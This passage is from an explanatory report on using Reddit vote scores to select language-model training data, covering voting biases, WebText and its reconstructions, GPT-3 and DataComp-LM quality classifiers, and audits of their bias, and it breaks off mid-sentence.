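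Even a direct request may not persuade people to reward disagreement. The subreddit r/unpopularopinion asks users to upvote opinions they consider unpopular. In interviews for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), users said that popular opinions still reached its front page, and a moderator pointed out that nobody can enforce a voting rule when votes are anonymous. Agreement with the group can also override a general dislike of hostility. Toxic posts did slightly worse across the 100 subreddits in *The Language of Approval*. But in r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit, the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than less upvoted ones, according to research cited in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024).

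None of this settles whether corrective replies have an advantage, because a reply that corrects a comment may be saying what most readers already think. It could then get many votes without anyone rewarding an unpopular view. A correction under a popular comment also gets some of that comment's exposure. A proper test would label whether each reply agrees with its parent comment and whether it agrees with the majority of the subreddit, then compare replies posted to the same parent within a few minutes of each other.

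The score also doesn't show how much voters disagreed, because it is only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) uses the upvote ratio to find posts that divide a community, averaging the ratio over ten requests per post to reduce noise from vote fuzzing. Reddit doesn't provide this ratio for comments, so a preference dataset can label a comment with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes "worse" than one with 15 upvotes and no downvotes.

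### Length, confidence and personal experience

Long answers don't have a consistent advantage in the available data. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested how well various methods could find the most upvoted answer to a question among roughly 50 candidates. A method scores 1 if it puts that answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Ranking by length alone scored an average of 0.06 in r/ELI5 (where people ask for simple explanations), 0.08 in r/Science and 0.15 in r/History. A random order would average about 0.09, so length helped only in r/History. But most of the candidates were answers to other, related questions, and the researchers had favoured highly upvoted ones, so the test can't show whether length matters when comparing two answers to the same question.

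Short comments can do well. The VASTU researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it had often treated brief, witty or casually profane comments as low effort although voters liked them. Their data exclude comments of five tokens or fewer, so the shortest jokes are missing.

Hedging slightly lowers a post's chance of a high score. The odds ratio is 0.97 for each standard deviation of extra tentative words, so it would take about ten to match the size of the effect of one standard deviation of extra questions. For comments, VASTU groups words of certainty with words of doubt and reasoning, so its figures can't distinguish confident answers from cautious ones. This evidence includes no good measurement of the more worrying possibility that voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

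The value of personal experience depends heavily on the subreddit. Words such as "I" and "my" are a rough sign that someone is describing their own life. In the VASTU data, these words moved a model's predictions towards approval in advice subreddits (+0.098) and away from it in science (−0.070) and question-and-answer subreddits (−0.066). These figures are average SHAP values, which estimate how much a feature contributed to each prediction. Averaging is crude because a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can average near zero. The difference in sign still makes sense, since a person asking about a debt may want to hear from someone who has been in debt, while a reader of r/AskHistorians wants evidence.

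### Differences between subreddits

Other features also help in some subreddits and hurt in others. Supportive, polite and agreeing language was the best predictor of approval in advice subreddits (+0.121) but counted slightly against a comment in gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048) and politics (−0.029). Questions helped a comment in science and question-and-answer subreddits and hurt it in advice and politics. Readable writing helped almost everywhere. A dataset that pools subreddits therefore contains some contradictory labels, unless the model's input shows which community each comment came from.

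It is less clear how much this matters in practice. VASTU concludes that value is "fundamentally contextual", but its best classifier reached 0.74 when trained on each subreddit separately and 0.73 when trained on all of them together. The gap was larger for a simpler model, 0.69 against 0.65. A likely reason is that a good classifier can recognize the subreddit from the text and use that subreddit's voting patterns. For example, a comment about a tax return probably comes from r/personalfinance.

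Goyal and colleagues found a wider gap for posts. Models trained on one subreddit had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for a single shared model tested on all 100. The biggest gains from local training, 0.10 to 0.23, came in subreddits with a distinctive subject or style, including r/nosleep (horror stories) and r/DnD. In r/selfie and several meme subreddits, the shared model did better by 0.10 to 0.17, probably because their short texts gave a local model too little to learn from. This suggests keeping the subreddit's name with every example in a dataset and checking results separately for each subreddit.

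### Who votes

Because votes are anonymous, outsiders can't compare the people who vote with those who only read. A survey of Reddit users would not solve this, since it would also count visitors who never vote. If a small group of voters had the same tastes as everyone else, their votes would be noisy but not biased. But if voters are more partisan or fonder of jokes than other readers, collecting more votes will not correct the difference.

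*She's Reddit* (2018) estimates participation in subreddits by gender and finds that all 14 of the humour subreddits it covers are strongly male. The people who vote on humour on Reddit are therefore probably mostly men, although the study counts people who write, and they may differ from those who vote.

Glenski and colleagues, as described by Medvedev and colleagues, found that users mostly vote on a post after only glancing at its title, without properly reading the content or the discussion. A vote on a link post may therefore reflect the headline rather than the linked page. Comments have no titles, so people who vote on them have probably read at least the beginning.

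Votes also influence who writes later, and over time they shift the supply of text towards voters' tastes. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) found in a matched comparison that users who had received gold or a high score went on to post slightly more often, and that their later posts scored 57% higher. The researchers treat this as an improvement in quality, but it may partly mean that people learn what their subreddit likes.

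### Popularity, usefulness and accuracy

*Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* cites interviews with moderators of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit that aims for accurate accounts of the past. The moderators said that visitors mostly upvote comments that seem attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. This is a serious objection to treating votes as a sign of quality. The moderators know the subject and read many answers, so their view deserves weight, but it is a judgement from experience, and they may remember popular wrong answers better than popular right ones.

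Rosset and colleagues treat upvotes as a sign that an answer is useful. They admit that the signal is noisy and open to position effects, but cite a 2019 study by Fu and Oh for the claim that upvotes generally match usefulness. In a survey of 212 Reddit users by Weld and colleagues, discussed in *The Language of Approval*, about half of the things respondents said they valued concerned the quality of content. But users may not upvote what they say they value, and the same paper warns that communities may reward entertainment over information.

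The two positions are compatible because usefulness and accuracy are different properties. A reader can tell whether an answer is clear, relevant and complete enough to act on. A reader who doesn't know the subject will find it much harder to judge whether a claim about medieval taxation is true, and most people vote without checking. Votes should therefore be better evidence of clarity and relevance than of truth, though they should be more reliable evidence of truth where many voters are experts.

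VASTU's manual review of a small sample of GPT-4o's errors offers a little support for the last point. Some comments that the model wrongly predicted would be popular sounded authoritative but were factually wrong, or lacked the nuance that communities such as r/AskHistorians expect. These comments scored low, so voters there had not simply rewarded an authoritative tone, although low exposure may explain some of the scores.

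A high score also doesn't show that an answer is the best possible one. Rosset and colleagues asked people to compare ChatGPT's answers with the most upvoted human answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and people chose ChatGPT's 57% of the time. Voters can only rank the answers that somebody posted. In a strictly moderated subreddit, they can only rank the answers that moderators allowed to stay, and much of a top answer's accuracy may be due to the moderators.

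## Choosing web pages by their Reddit score: WebText and its copies

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on a collection of web pages called WebText. A page qualified if a link to it on Reddit had a score of at least 3. That score comes from votes on the link post, which may reflect little more than the post's title. If a thread links to a newspaper article, WebText includes the article but none of the comments under it, although people sometimes think GPT-2 learned from Reddit conversations.

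### How OpenAI built WebText

Most earlier language models had trained on a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted more variety, because they suspected that a large model would learn tasks like translation from examples that occur naturally across the web. Common Crawl has the variety but also many unintelligible pages. The earlier team that had complained of them got its best results by keeping only the documents most similar to the test it wanted to pass. Radford and colleagues didn't want to choose their tasks in advance, so they needed a sign of quality that had nothing to do with any test. They used Reddit scores, in these steps:

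1. They collected all links from Reddit to outside pages that had received at least 3 karma, 45 million links in total.
2. They extracted the text of the pages with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which try to separate an article from the menus and advertising around it.
3. They dropped all Wikipedia pages. Many test datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a model trained on it might already have seen the test material.
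4. They removed duplicates and non-English pages and cleaned the rest with rules that they did not publish.

The version of WebText used for GPT-2 has no links from after December 2017. It contains slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, or about 5,000 characters per document. The number of documents is less than a fifth of the 45 million links, although the 45 million may describe a later version. The paper has no breakdown of the losses, but links to images and videos have no article to extract, several posts can link to the same page, and some pages will have disappeared before anyone collected them.

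Removing non-English pages did not remove all the French. A language detector found about 10 MB of it, one part in 4,000, and the paper's examples are French phrases quoted inside English pages. GPT-2 learned from this text to translate French into English, though badly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that also had no translated examples to learn from. Filtering by Reddit score has the same limitation, because users vote on a link, but the dataset includes everything on the page.

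Radford and colleagues claimed only that the score was a rough indicator of whether users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenAI goes further in the notes to its GPT-2 code, adding that the rule leads to higher quality than Common Crawl, but it gives no measurement. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 model, also goes further, saying the idea was that users "would only upvote high-quality text content". Radford and colleagues' wording is more accurate, because jokes also do well on Reddit.

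### What a score of 3 requires

A post needs only two net upvotes from other people to reach a score of 3, but at least half of the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment scored lower.

Whether a link gets those two votes depends partly on its exposure. Suppose 5% of viewers upvote a link and nobody downvotes it. If 20 people see the link, it gets one upvote on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent and fairly rare events happen, then gives a 74% chance of no upvotes or only one, so the link passes 26% of the time. If 200 people see it, the average is ten upvotes and the link almost always passes. In general,

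chance of passing = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

where m is the number of viewers multiplied by the share who upvote.

| Share of viewers who upvote | 20 viewers | 50 viewers | 200 viewers | 1,000 viewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 26% | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 15% | 80% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A link that 1% of viewers like passes 59% of the time if 200 people see it, while a link that 5% of viewers like passes less than half as often if only 20 people see it. In r/news, almost any link with some appeal will pass if it gets a normal audience and few downvotes. The rule is much stricter in a subreddit with a few dozen regular readers, which probably puts specialist pages at the greatest disadvantage.

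Raising the threshold would make the problem worse. With a minimum score of 10, a link that 5% of 200 viewers like would still pass about 67% of the time. A link that 15% of 20 viewers like would pass less than 1% of the time, down from 80%, even though the share of viewers who like it is three times as large. A builder who wants a stricter filter would do better to set a separate threshold for each subreddit, for example by keeping the top quarter of its links.

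Scores near the threshold are also the least reliable. Vote fuzzing affects the public archive of Reddit posts and comments that *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) documents, and an error of one point can decide whether a link with a score of 2 or 3 gets in, though it makes no difference to a link with a score of 500.

### OpenWebText, OpenWebText2 and WebText2

OpenAI never published the full WebText dataset. It released 250,000 documents from the test set so that researchers could compare them with GPT-2's output, and other people rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the first well-known copy, OpenWebText. They replaced OpenAI's unpublished cleaning rules with their own, removing near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* lists 8,013,769 documents, almost exactly as many as in the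 original.

The contents of WebText and OpenWebText are much less alike. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), who had access to WebText, found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the two datasets overlap by only about 29%, with at least 2.3 million documents appearing in both. They counted two documents as the same only if their sets of five-character sequences were at least 90% identical. A page could fail this test if its owner had edited it or if another program had extracted it differently, so the datasets probably share more pages than the study counted. Even so, a result from OpenWebText may not hold for WebText.

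Descriptions of OpenWebText's threshold also differ. Gehman and colleagues give it as 3 or more, while *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019) gives it as more than 3. A minimum of 4 takes three net votes instead of two. The link seen by 20 people, each with a 5% chance of upvoting it, would then pass 8% of the time instead of 26%.

EleutherAI, an open research group, later built OpenWebText2 as part of the Pile, a large public training corpus. According to its documentation, the main changes were more recent links, pages in all languages, published code, and details of the Reddit posts that linked to each page.

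| | WebText | OpenWebText | OpenWebText2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts covered | To December 2017 | To December 2017 | 2005 to April 2020 |
| Minimum score | 3 | 3 in most descriptions | 3, combined across posts |
| Languages | English | English | All |
| Documents | Slightly over 8 million | 8.0 million | 17.1 million |
| Text | 40 GB | 40 GB | 66 GB |
| Public | Sample only | Yes | Yes |

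*Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) reports that the builders listed every post that linked to a page, gave the page an aggregate score, and removed pages that scored below 3. A good page can therefore pass through later posts even if its first one got little attention, which is useful because good links often fail at first. But if the aggregate is a plain sum, it includes the point that every post automatically starts with, so a page linked in three posts that nobody else voted on would score 3 and pass.

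The effect is large for links with small audiences. Take again a link that 5% of viewers upvote, with 20 viewers each time somebody posts it:

| Times posted | Passes if one post must reach 3 | Passes if scores are added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 46% | 86% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |

Spammers and fans of a site post the same link repeatedly, which can easily get it past a filter that simply adds up the scores of its posts. Anyone reusing the method could subtract 1 from each post's score before adding, and require a total of at least 2.

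WebText2 is OpenAI's expanded version of WebText, used to train GPT-3, and is a different dataset from OpenWebText2. Brown and colleagues (2020) report that it contained 19 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens in GPT-3's training collection, or just under 4%, but made up 22% of the training mix. Training went through WebText2 an average of 2.9 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI therefore trusted pages chosen by Reddit users a good deal more than the rest of the web, even after filtering the rest with a classifier.

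### What the corpora contain

OpenAI's model card for GPT-2 lists the 15 largest sources of WebText by volume: Google, Archive, Blogspot, GitHub, The New York Times, WordPress, The Washington Post, Wikia, the BBC, The Guardian, eBay, Pastebin, CNN, Yahoo and the Huffington Post. eBay and Pastebin, a site where people post text of any kind, are less expected than the newspapers, blogs and code. They are there because Reddit users can find a link useful for a day even if the page isn't good reading. Gehman and colleagues found that almost all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites.

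Some popular news articles are also used to test language models. Radford and colleagues found that WebText contained about 15% of the news documents in CoQA, a reading comprehension test, and that GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those documents. GPT-2 had not seen the questions, which came out after WebText was collected. Anyone building a dataset from widely shared pages should check for such overlap.

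Gehman and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of WebText and OpenWebText. They scored documents with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool classed 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000) as toxic. To check the tool, three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. The tool has known biases, such as giving higher toxicity scores to African American English.

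WebText's worse result is surprising, because OpenAI had used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. The other labels in the audit are a reason for some caution about this result. Flirtation, threats and attacks on identity are all more common in OpenWebText than in WebText. Each of the eight labels applies to between 4.1% and 5.0% of documents in WebText, while the rates in OpenWebText range from 1.4% to 7.9%. Such different kinds of language would not normally occur at nearly the same rate. Perhaps about 4% of WebText consists of documents that received every label, such as garbled pages, or perhaps something went wrong in the scoring.

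Gehman and colleagues also looked at where the pages came from, but WebText has no record of its links, so they could trace only the 2.3 million documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 272,000 of these came from news sites that an outside rating classed as low or mixed in factual reliability. They give this as 12% of the documents with a rating, but it is also 12% of all 2.3 million, so the share among rated documents would be higher if some had no rating. Unreliable news sites also had a larger proportion of toxic pages.

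Users had shared at least 63,000 of the traced documents on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (put behind a warning), including 40,000 on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. In OpenWebText as a whole, the number was at least 212,000, or about 3%. These are minimums because the records are incomplete. A link shared on r/The_Donald can lead to an ordinary newspaper article that people also shared elsewhere, so the numbers don't measure how much of the text is extremist. But pages shared on these subreddits were more toxic than average, which makes sense if voters there reward hostility towards outsiders. A score threshold can't correct for this because it counts approval from any community equally.

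Gehman and colleagues did not run the same measurement on unfiltered web pages. Instead, they compare their rates with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive or toxic, and conclude that the corpora roughly reflect the natural rate. OpenWebText's rate falls within that range, and WebText's is above it. The audit shows that the filter lets a lot of toxic material through, but it can't show whether filtering by Reddit score makes a corpus more or less toxic than a random sample of the web.

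Gehman and colleagues also object that Reddit users are disproportionately male, so selecting by their votes changes whose language and views a model learns from. A higher score threshold wouldn't fix this either, because the same people would still be voting.

### Does the filter make a better model?

The main argument for the filter is its low cost. If 45 million links each got at least two upvotes, Reddit users had made at least 90 million favourable judgements. Paid reviewers spending one minute on each link would need 750,000 hours, or about 375 people working full time for a year. OpenAI only had to collect the links. Noise in the judgements matters little, because one mediocre page among 8 million does little harm and there are usually other pages like any good one that is missing.

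GPT-2's results are weak evidence that the judgements were good. It set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on them, but it was also unusually large, so its size or the amount and variety of its training text could explain the results. Radford and colleagues did not report results for an equally large model trained on Common Crawl.

The T5 researchers came closest to a proper comparison. They took twelve months of Common Crawl, applied the same cleaning rules that they used for their own dataset, C4, and kept only pages that had a Reddit score of at least 3. This left 17 GB, compared with 745 GB for C4. They then trained the same model on each dataset and tested both on a range of tasks, with these results in the T5 paper:

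| Test | C4, 745 GB | Pages with a Reddit score of 3 or more, 17 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.28 | 84.03 |
| SuperGLUE (harder version) | 71.36 | 71.40 |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 80.88 | 81.42 |
| Summarizing news | 19.24 | 19.31 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 26.80 |
| English to French | 39.82 | 39.74 |
| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 27.59 |

Most of these differences are too small to matter. The gain on GLUE is about three times the typical variation between repeated runs of the C4 model, so it is probably real, and the gain on SQuAD may be too. Still, the Reddit pages did as well as a dataset over 40 times their size, which is a good argument for the filter for someone with a limited budget for storing and cleaning text.

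However, this doesn't tell us whether the threshold of 3 helped. The Reddit pages differ from C4 in two ways at once: somebody thought each page worth posting, and other users then voted for it. They also come from a longer period. Separating these effects would take three datasets with the same size, dates and cleaning:

- random web pages
- pages that somebody posted on Reddit, whatever their score
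- pages that reached a score of 3

If the second did as well as the third, the votes would be adding nothing. No such experiment seems to have been published, and either result is plausible. People rarely post the kind of gibberish that fills Common Crawl, which might leave little for the votes to filter out. But spammers post a lot of links that nobody upvotes, and the threshold removes those.

OpenWebText2 might make the experiment easier, but sources conflict on whether its raw version includes low-scoring pages. Its documentation describes that version as filtered only by URL, so it would include those pages along with their scores. According to the Pile's datasheet, however, the builders removed pages scoring below 3 before downloading anything. If the datasheet is right, researchers would have to download the low-scoring pages themselves, and many no longer exist.

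### Later corpora

The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest later example of an open corpus that uses link scores. OpenWebText2 is one of its 22 sources and has 10% of the total weight. The builders repeated the sources they considered better, so one pass through the Pile includes each OpenWebText2 page twice and each page from the Common Crawl portion once. Models trained on the Pile did better than models trained on Common Crawl alone, but with so many sources, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Reddit scores.

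The Reddit portion of *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, consists of posts and comments rather than the web pages they link to. *Dolma* removed comments with fewer than 3 votes, citing WebText and OpenWebText as precedents. *The Pile* similarly kept up to three Stack Exchange answers per question, each with at least three upvotes. Dataset builders seem to have copied the threshold of 3 from earlier datasets without testing it against alternatives such as 2 or 5.

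The precedent is also weaker for comments than for links. One reason given for Dolma's rule is that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread, but those comments could score low because fewer people see them. Dolma's other rules probably remove more junk. They require comments to have at least 500 characters, which removes most one-line jokes, and they exclude 26,123 banned or adult subreddits.

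## Extending the filter with quality classifiers

WebText covers about 8 million pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 200 billion documents in Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, which is 25,000 times as many. Reddit users have linked to only a small fraction of them, so since 2020 dataset builders have used quality classifiers to cover the rest. They train a classifier to distinguish a reference set from ordinary web pages, then use it to score every page in the archive.

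### GPT-3's classifier

OpenAI describes its quality classifier in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. The positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. The program split each page into words, assigned each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counted the words in each slot, ignoring their order. A logistic regression then gave each slot a weight, added up the weighted counts and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the page uses words much as the positive examples do.

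The negative examples were random web pages, some of them presumably good, so the classifier could only learn how text from WebText, Wikipedia or books differs from the average web page. It could not learn what separates an upvoted link from an ignored one, because the negative examples were not links that Reddit users had posted and then ignored.

A fixed cut-off would have removed everything that looked unlike the reference set. OpenAI wanted to keep some of those pages, so it made the cut-off random. For each page, a program drew a number from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, and kept the page if

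random draw > 1 − score

The paper gives the distribution's shape parameter, α, as 9 and names the function in numpy, a programming library, that made the draws. Values from that function start at 0, and the chance that one exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−α). (In the textbook version values start at 1, and the rule would keep every page.) The chance of keeping a page is therefore

(2 − score)^(−9)

A page scored 0.9 has a 1.1^(−9), or 42%, chance of being kept, while a page scored 0.3 has a 1.7^(−9), or 0.8%, chance. The first page is 50 times as likely to be kept, but if the archive has 50 times as many pages like the second, the filter will keep about equal numbers of both. OpenAI chose the value 9 to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText.

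Gao and colleagues used the same rule for the Common Crawl portion of the Pile, with α set to 3, which is much more lenient:

| Page's score | Chance of keeping, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping, α = 3 (the Pile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

At this setting they kept 24% of documents, which suggests that most pages scored low. They picked 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, not because they had found it best for a model. They had also tried the entire Pile as the reference set but rejected it because of its "low sensitivity", and took their positive examples only from OpenWebText2. The Pile's web pages are therefore the clearest case of Reddit votes on links determining which pages were kept among those that nobody voted on.

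Filters of this kind don't have a good record. Leo Gao, the first author of the Pile paper, tested them in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). He again used OpenWebText2 as the reference set, built 40 GB training sets with α between 1 and 8, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Two later papers cite the study as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse. Gao suggested Goodhart's law as the explanation: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The highest-scoring pages may share the vocabulary of popular links but lack what made those links worth reading.

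### The DataComp-LM classifier

DataComp-LM, by Li and colleagues, is a contest between datasets. Participants select pages from the same archive, train a model with a fixed recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. The most stable measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 of those tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

The filter that performed best in DataComp-LM's own comparisons uses fastText, a fast classifier that here assigns weights to words and pairs of adjacent words. Its training data consisted of 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random pages from a cleaned web archive. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and half came from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5). An ELI5 thread qualified if its post scored at least 0 and had at least 3 comments, and its best comment scored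 at least 5. Each ELI5 example combined the post with its top-scoring comment, or the longest of them if there was a tie.

The condition on posts excludes very little, because a post can have one more downvote than upvotes and still pass. The comment needs four net upvotes, which isn't many in a subreddit as large as ELI5. The rule doesn't correct for early posting, so the chosen comment will often not be the best one. This probably does little harm, because the classifier needs examples of decent explanations, and training on the runner-up would have had almost the same effect.

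Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of the documents that reached the classifier. Earlier cleaning and deduplication had already discarded most of the archive, and the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. They compared reference sets by training 7-billion-parameter models. MMLU in this table is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns a score of 25.

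| Reference set for the classifier | Share of documents kept | CORE | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (similar to GPT-3's) | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier (from a separate comparison) | 100% | 38.3 | 25.4 |

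Most of the MMLU results are too close to chance to be informative, so CORE is the better guide. OpenWebText2, the set chosen by votes on links, came last. The separate comparison probably started from the same pages, since it reports the same scores for the winning filter, 41.0 and 29.2. If so, a classifier trained on OpenWebText2 did 3.6 points worse than no classifier. Li and colleagues could not repeat runs often enough to measure chance variation, but the result agrees with Gao's.

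This result need not conflict with the T5 experiment, in which pages chosen by Reddit score did as well as a much larger set of ordinary web text. T5 trained on pages that people had chosen, whereas a classifier chooses pages with similar words. Since news sites dominate OpenWebText2's predecessor, the classifier may largely favor pages that resemble news articles.

The success of the ELI5 mixture isn't clear evidence that votes help either. The comparison doesn't include ELI5 alone, OpenHermes alone, or ELI5 threads with a randomly chosen comment in place of the top one, so the gain could come from the synthetic half or from the question-and-answer format of both halves. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the positive set as mostly instructions and answers on many topics, in contrast to encyclopedic or book-style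 prose.

The classifier's weights show traces of both halves. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the features that raise a page's score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Generate", "Edit:" and "ELI5". Reddit users write "Edit:" when they change a comment after posting it. A page can therefore score higher for looking like a Reddit thread or a chatbot exercise, whether or not its explanation is good.

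Training on the filtered data still produced a strong model. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly DCLM-Baseline with some added code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Copied test questions don't explain the result, because when Li and colleagues repeated a smaller training run without the MMLU overlaps they could find, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Pages written in a question-and-answer style may still help a model on tests in that style.

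Later datasets have reused the classifier, its reference set, or both. *GneissWeb* (2025) applies the original classifier and a second one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains its own classifier but includes OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 among the positive examples. Li and colleagues also say that Nemotron-CC, OLMo 2 and WebOrganizer build on their benchmark or curation methods, though that could refer to more than the classifier. Votes on ELI5 comments have had some influence on several corpora whose users may not know that Reddit was involved.

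### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

A quality classifier can also favour some groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this on 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in newspapers from 1,410 American high schools. These newspapers cover similar subjects in places with very different incomes. OpenAI had not released its classifier, so the researchers rebuilt it from the description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as positive examples. Their version distinguished these sources from Common Crawl with 92% accuracy.

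They then averaged the scores for each school and compared 968 schools using census and education data. Each estimate below holds the other factors constant.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
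| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Compared with a public school in a rural county, one in an urban county with four times the students, four times the local home values and 30 percentage points more adults with degrees has an expected average score about 0.12 higher. Under GPT-3's rule, raising an article's score from 0.30 to 0.42 nearly doubles its chance of being kept, from 0.8% to 1.6%. However, these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

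Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5.

Richer schools may also have better-edited newspapers, and the study has no independent ratings of the articles that could rule this out. Gururangan and colleagues also checked the filter against other standards of good writing. It gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and the essay's topic mattered far more. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. So the filter doesn't measure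 accuracy or skill, whatever explains the gap between schools.

None of this isolates the effect of votes. Reddit links made up a third of the positive examples, and Wikipedia's impersonal style alone could explain the penalty for "I" and "you". Reddit's voters don't consistently share that preference, since words like "I" correlate with approval in advice subreddits. Training a filter on the links alone would be a cleaner test. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat web pages where people describe themselves, trained such a filter on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText2. The school results may not apply to the DataComp-LM classifier, because its reference set is much more conversational.

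### Other filters in the same pipeline

Most corpora also pass through filters for offensive language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers of this kind on sentences from Common Crawl. One of the classifiers was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The word list of sexual terms used for Google's C4 dataset flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

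Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that the filters would remove 99.3% of all mentions of Central Americans. The differences between groups are more informative, but they depend heavily on the filter. For example, a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

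Two students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary removals may be lower. The audit did not cover quality classifiers, but losses accumulate across filtering stages. A group that loses slightly more text at each stage may end up with much less text in the corpus than an audit of any single filter would suggest.

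### The dispute over classifier filtering

Li and colleagues' results are the main argument for quality classifiers. Two recent papers accept that these classifiers can raise benchmark scores but challenge the usual explanation for the gain and the assumption that it will last.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first published as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring part of a web archive. They tried several reference sets, including the mixture of OpenHermes and ELI5, and varied the strictness of the filter, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any during training. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The models also got better at predicting the reference set's own text at first, but then got worse as the filter became stricter.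 They should have kept improving if the filter worked by finding pages like the reference set. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

The explanation lies in how the score works. An ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio

how common such pages are in the reference set / how common they are on the web

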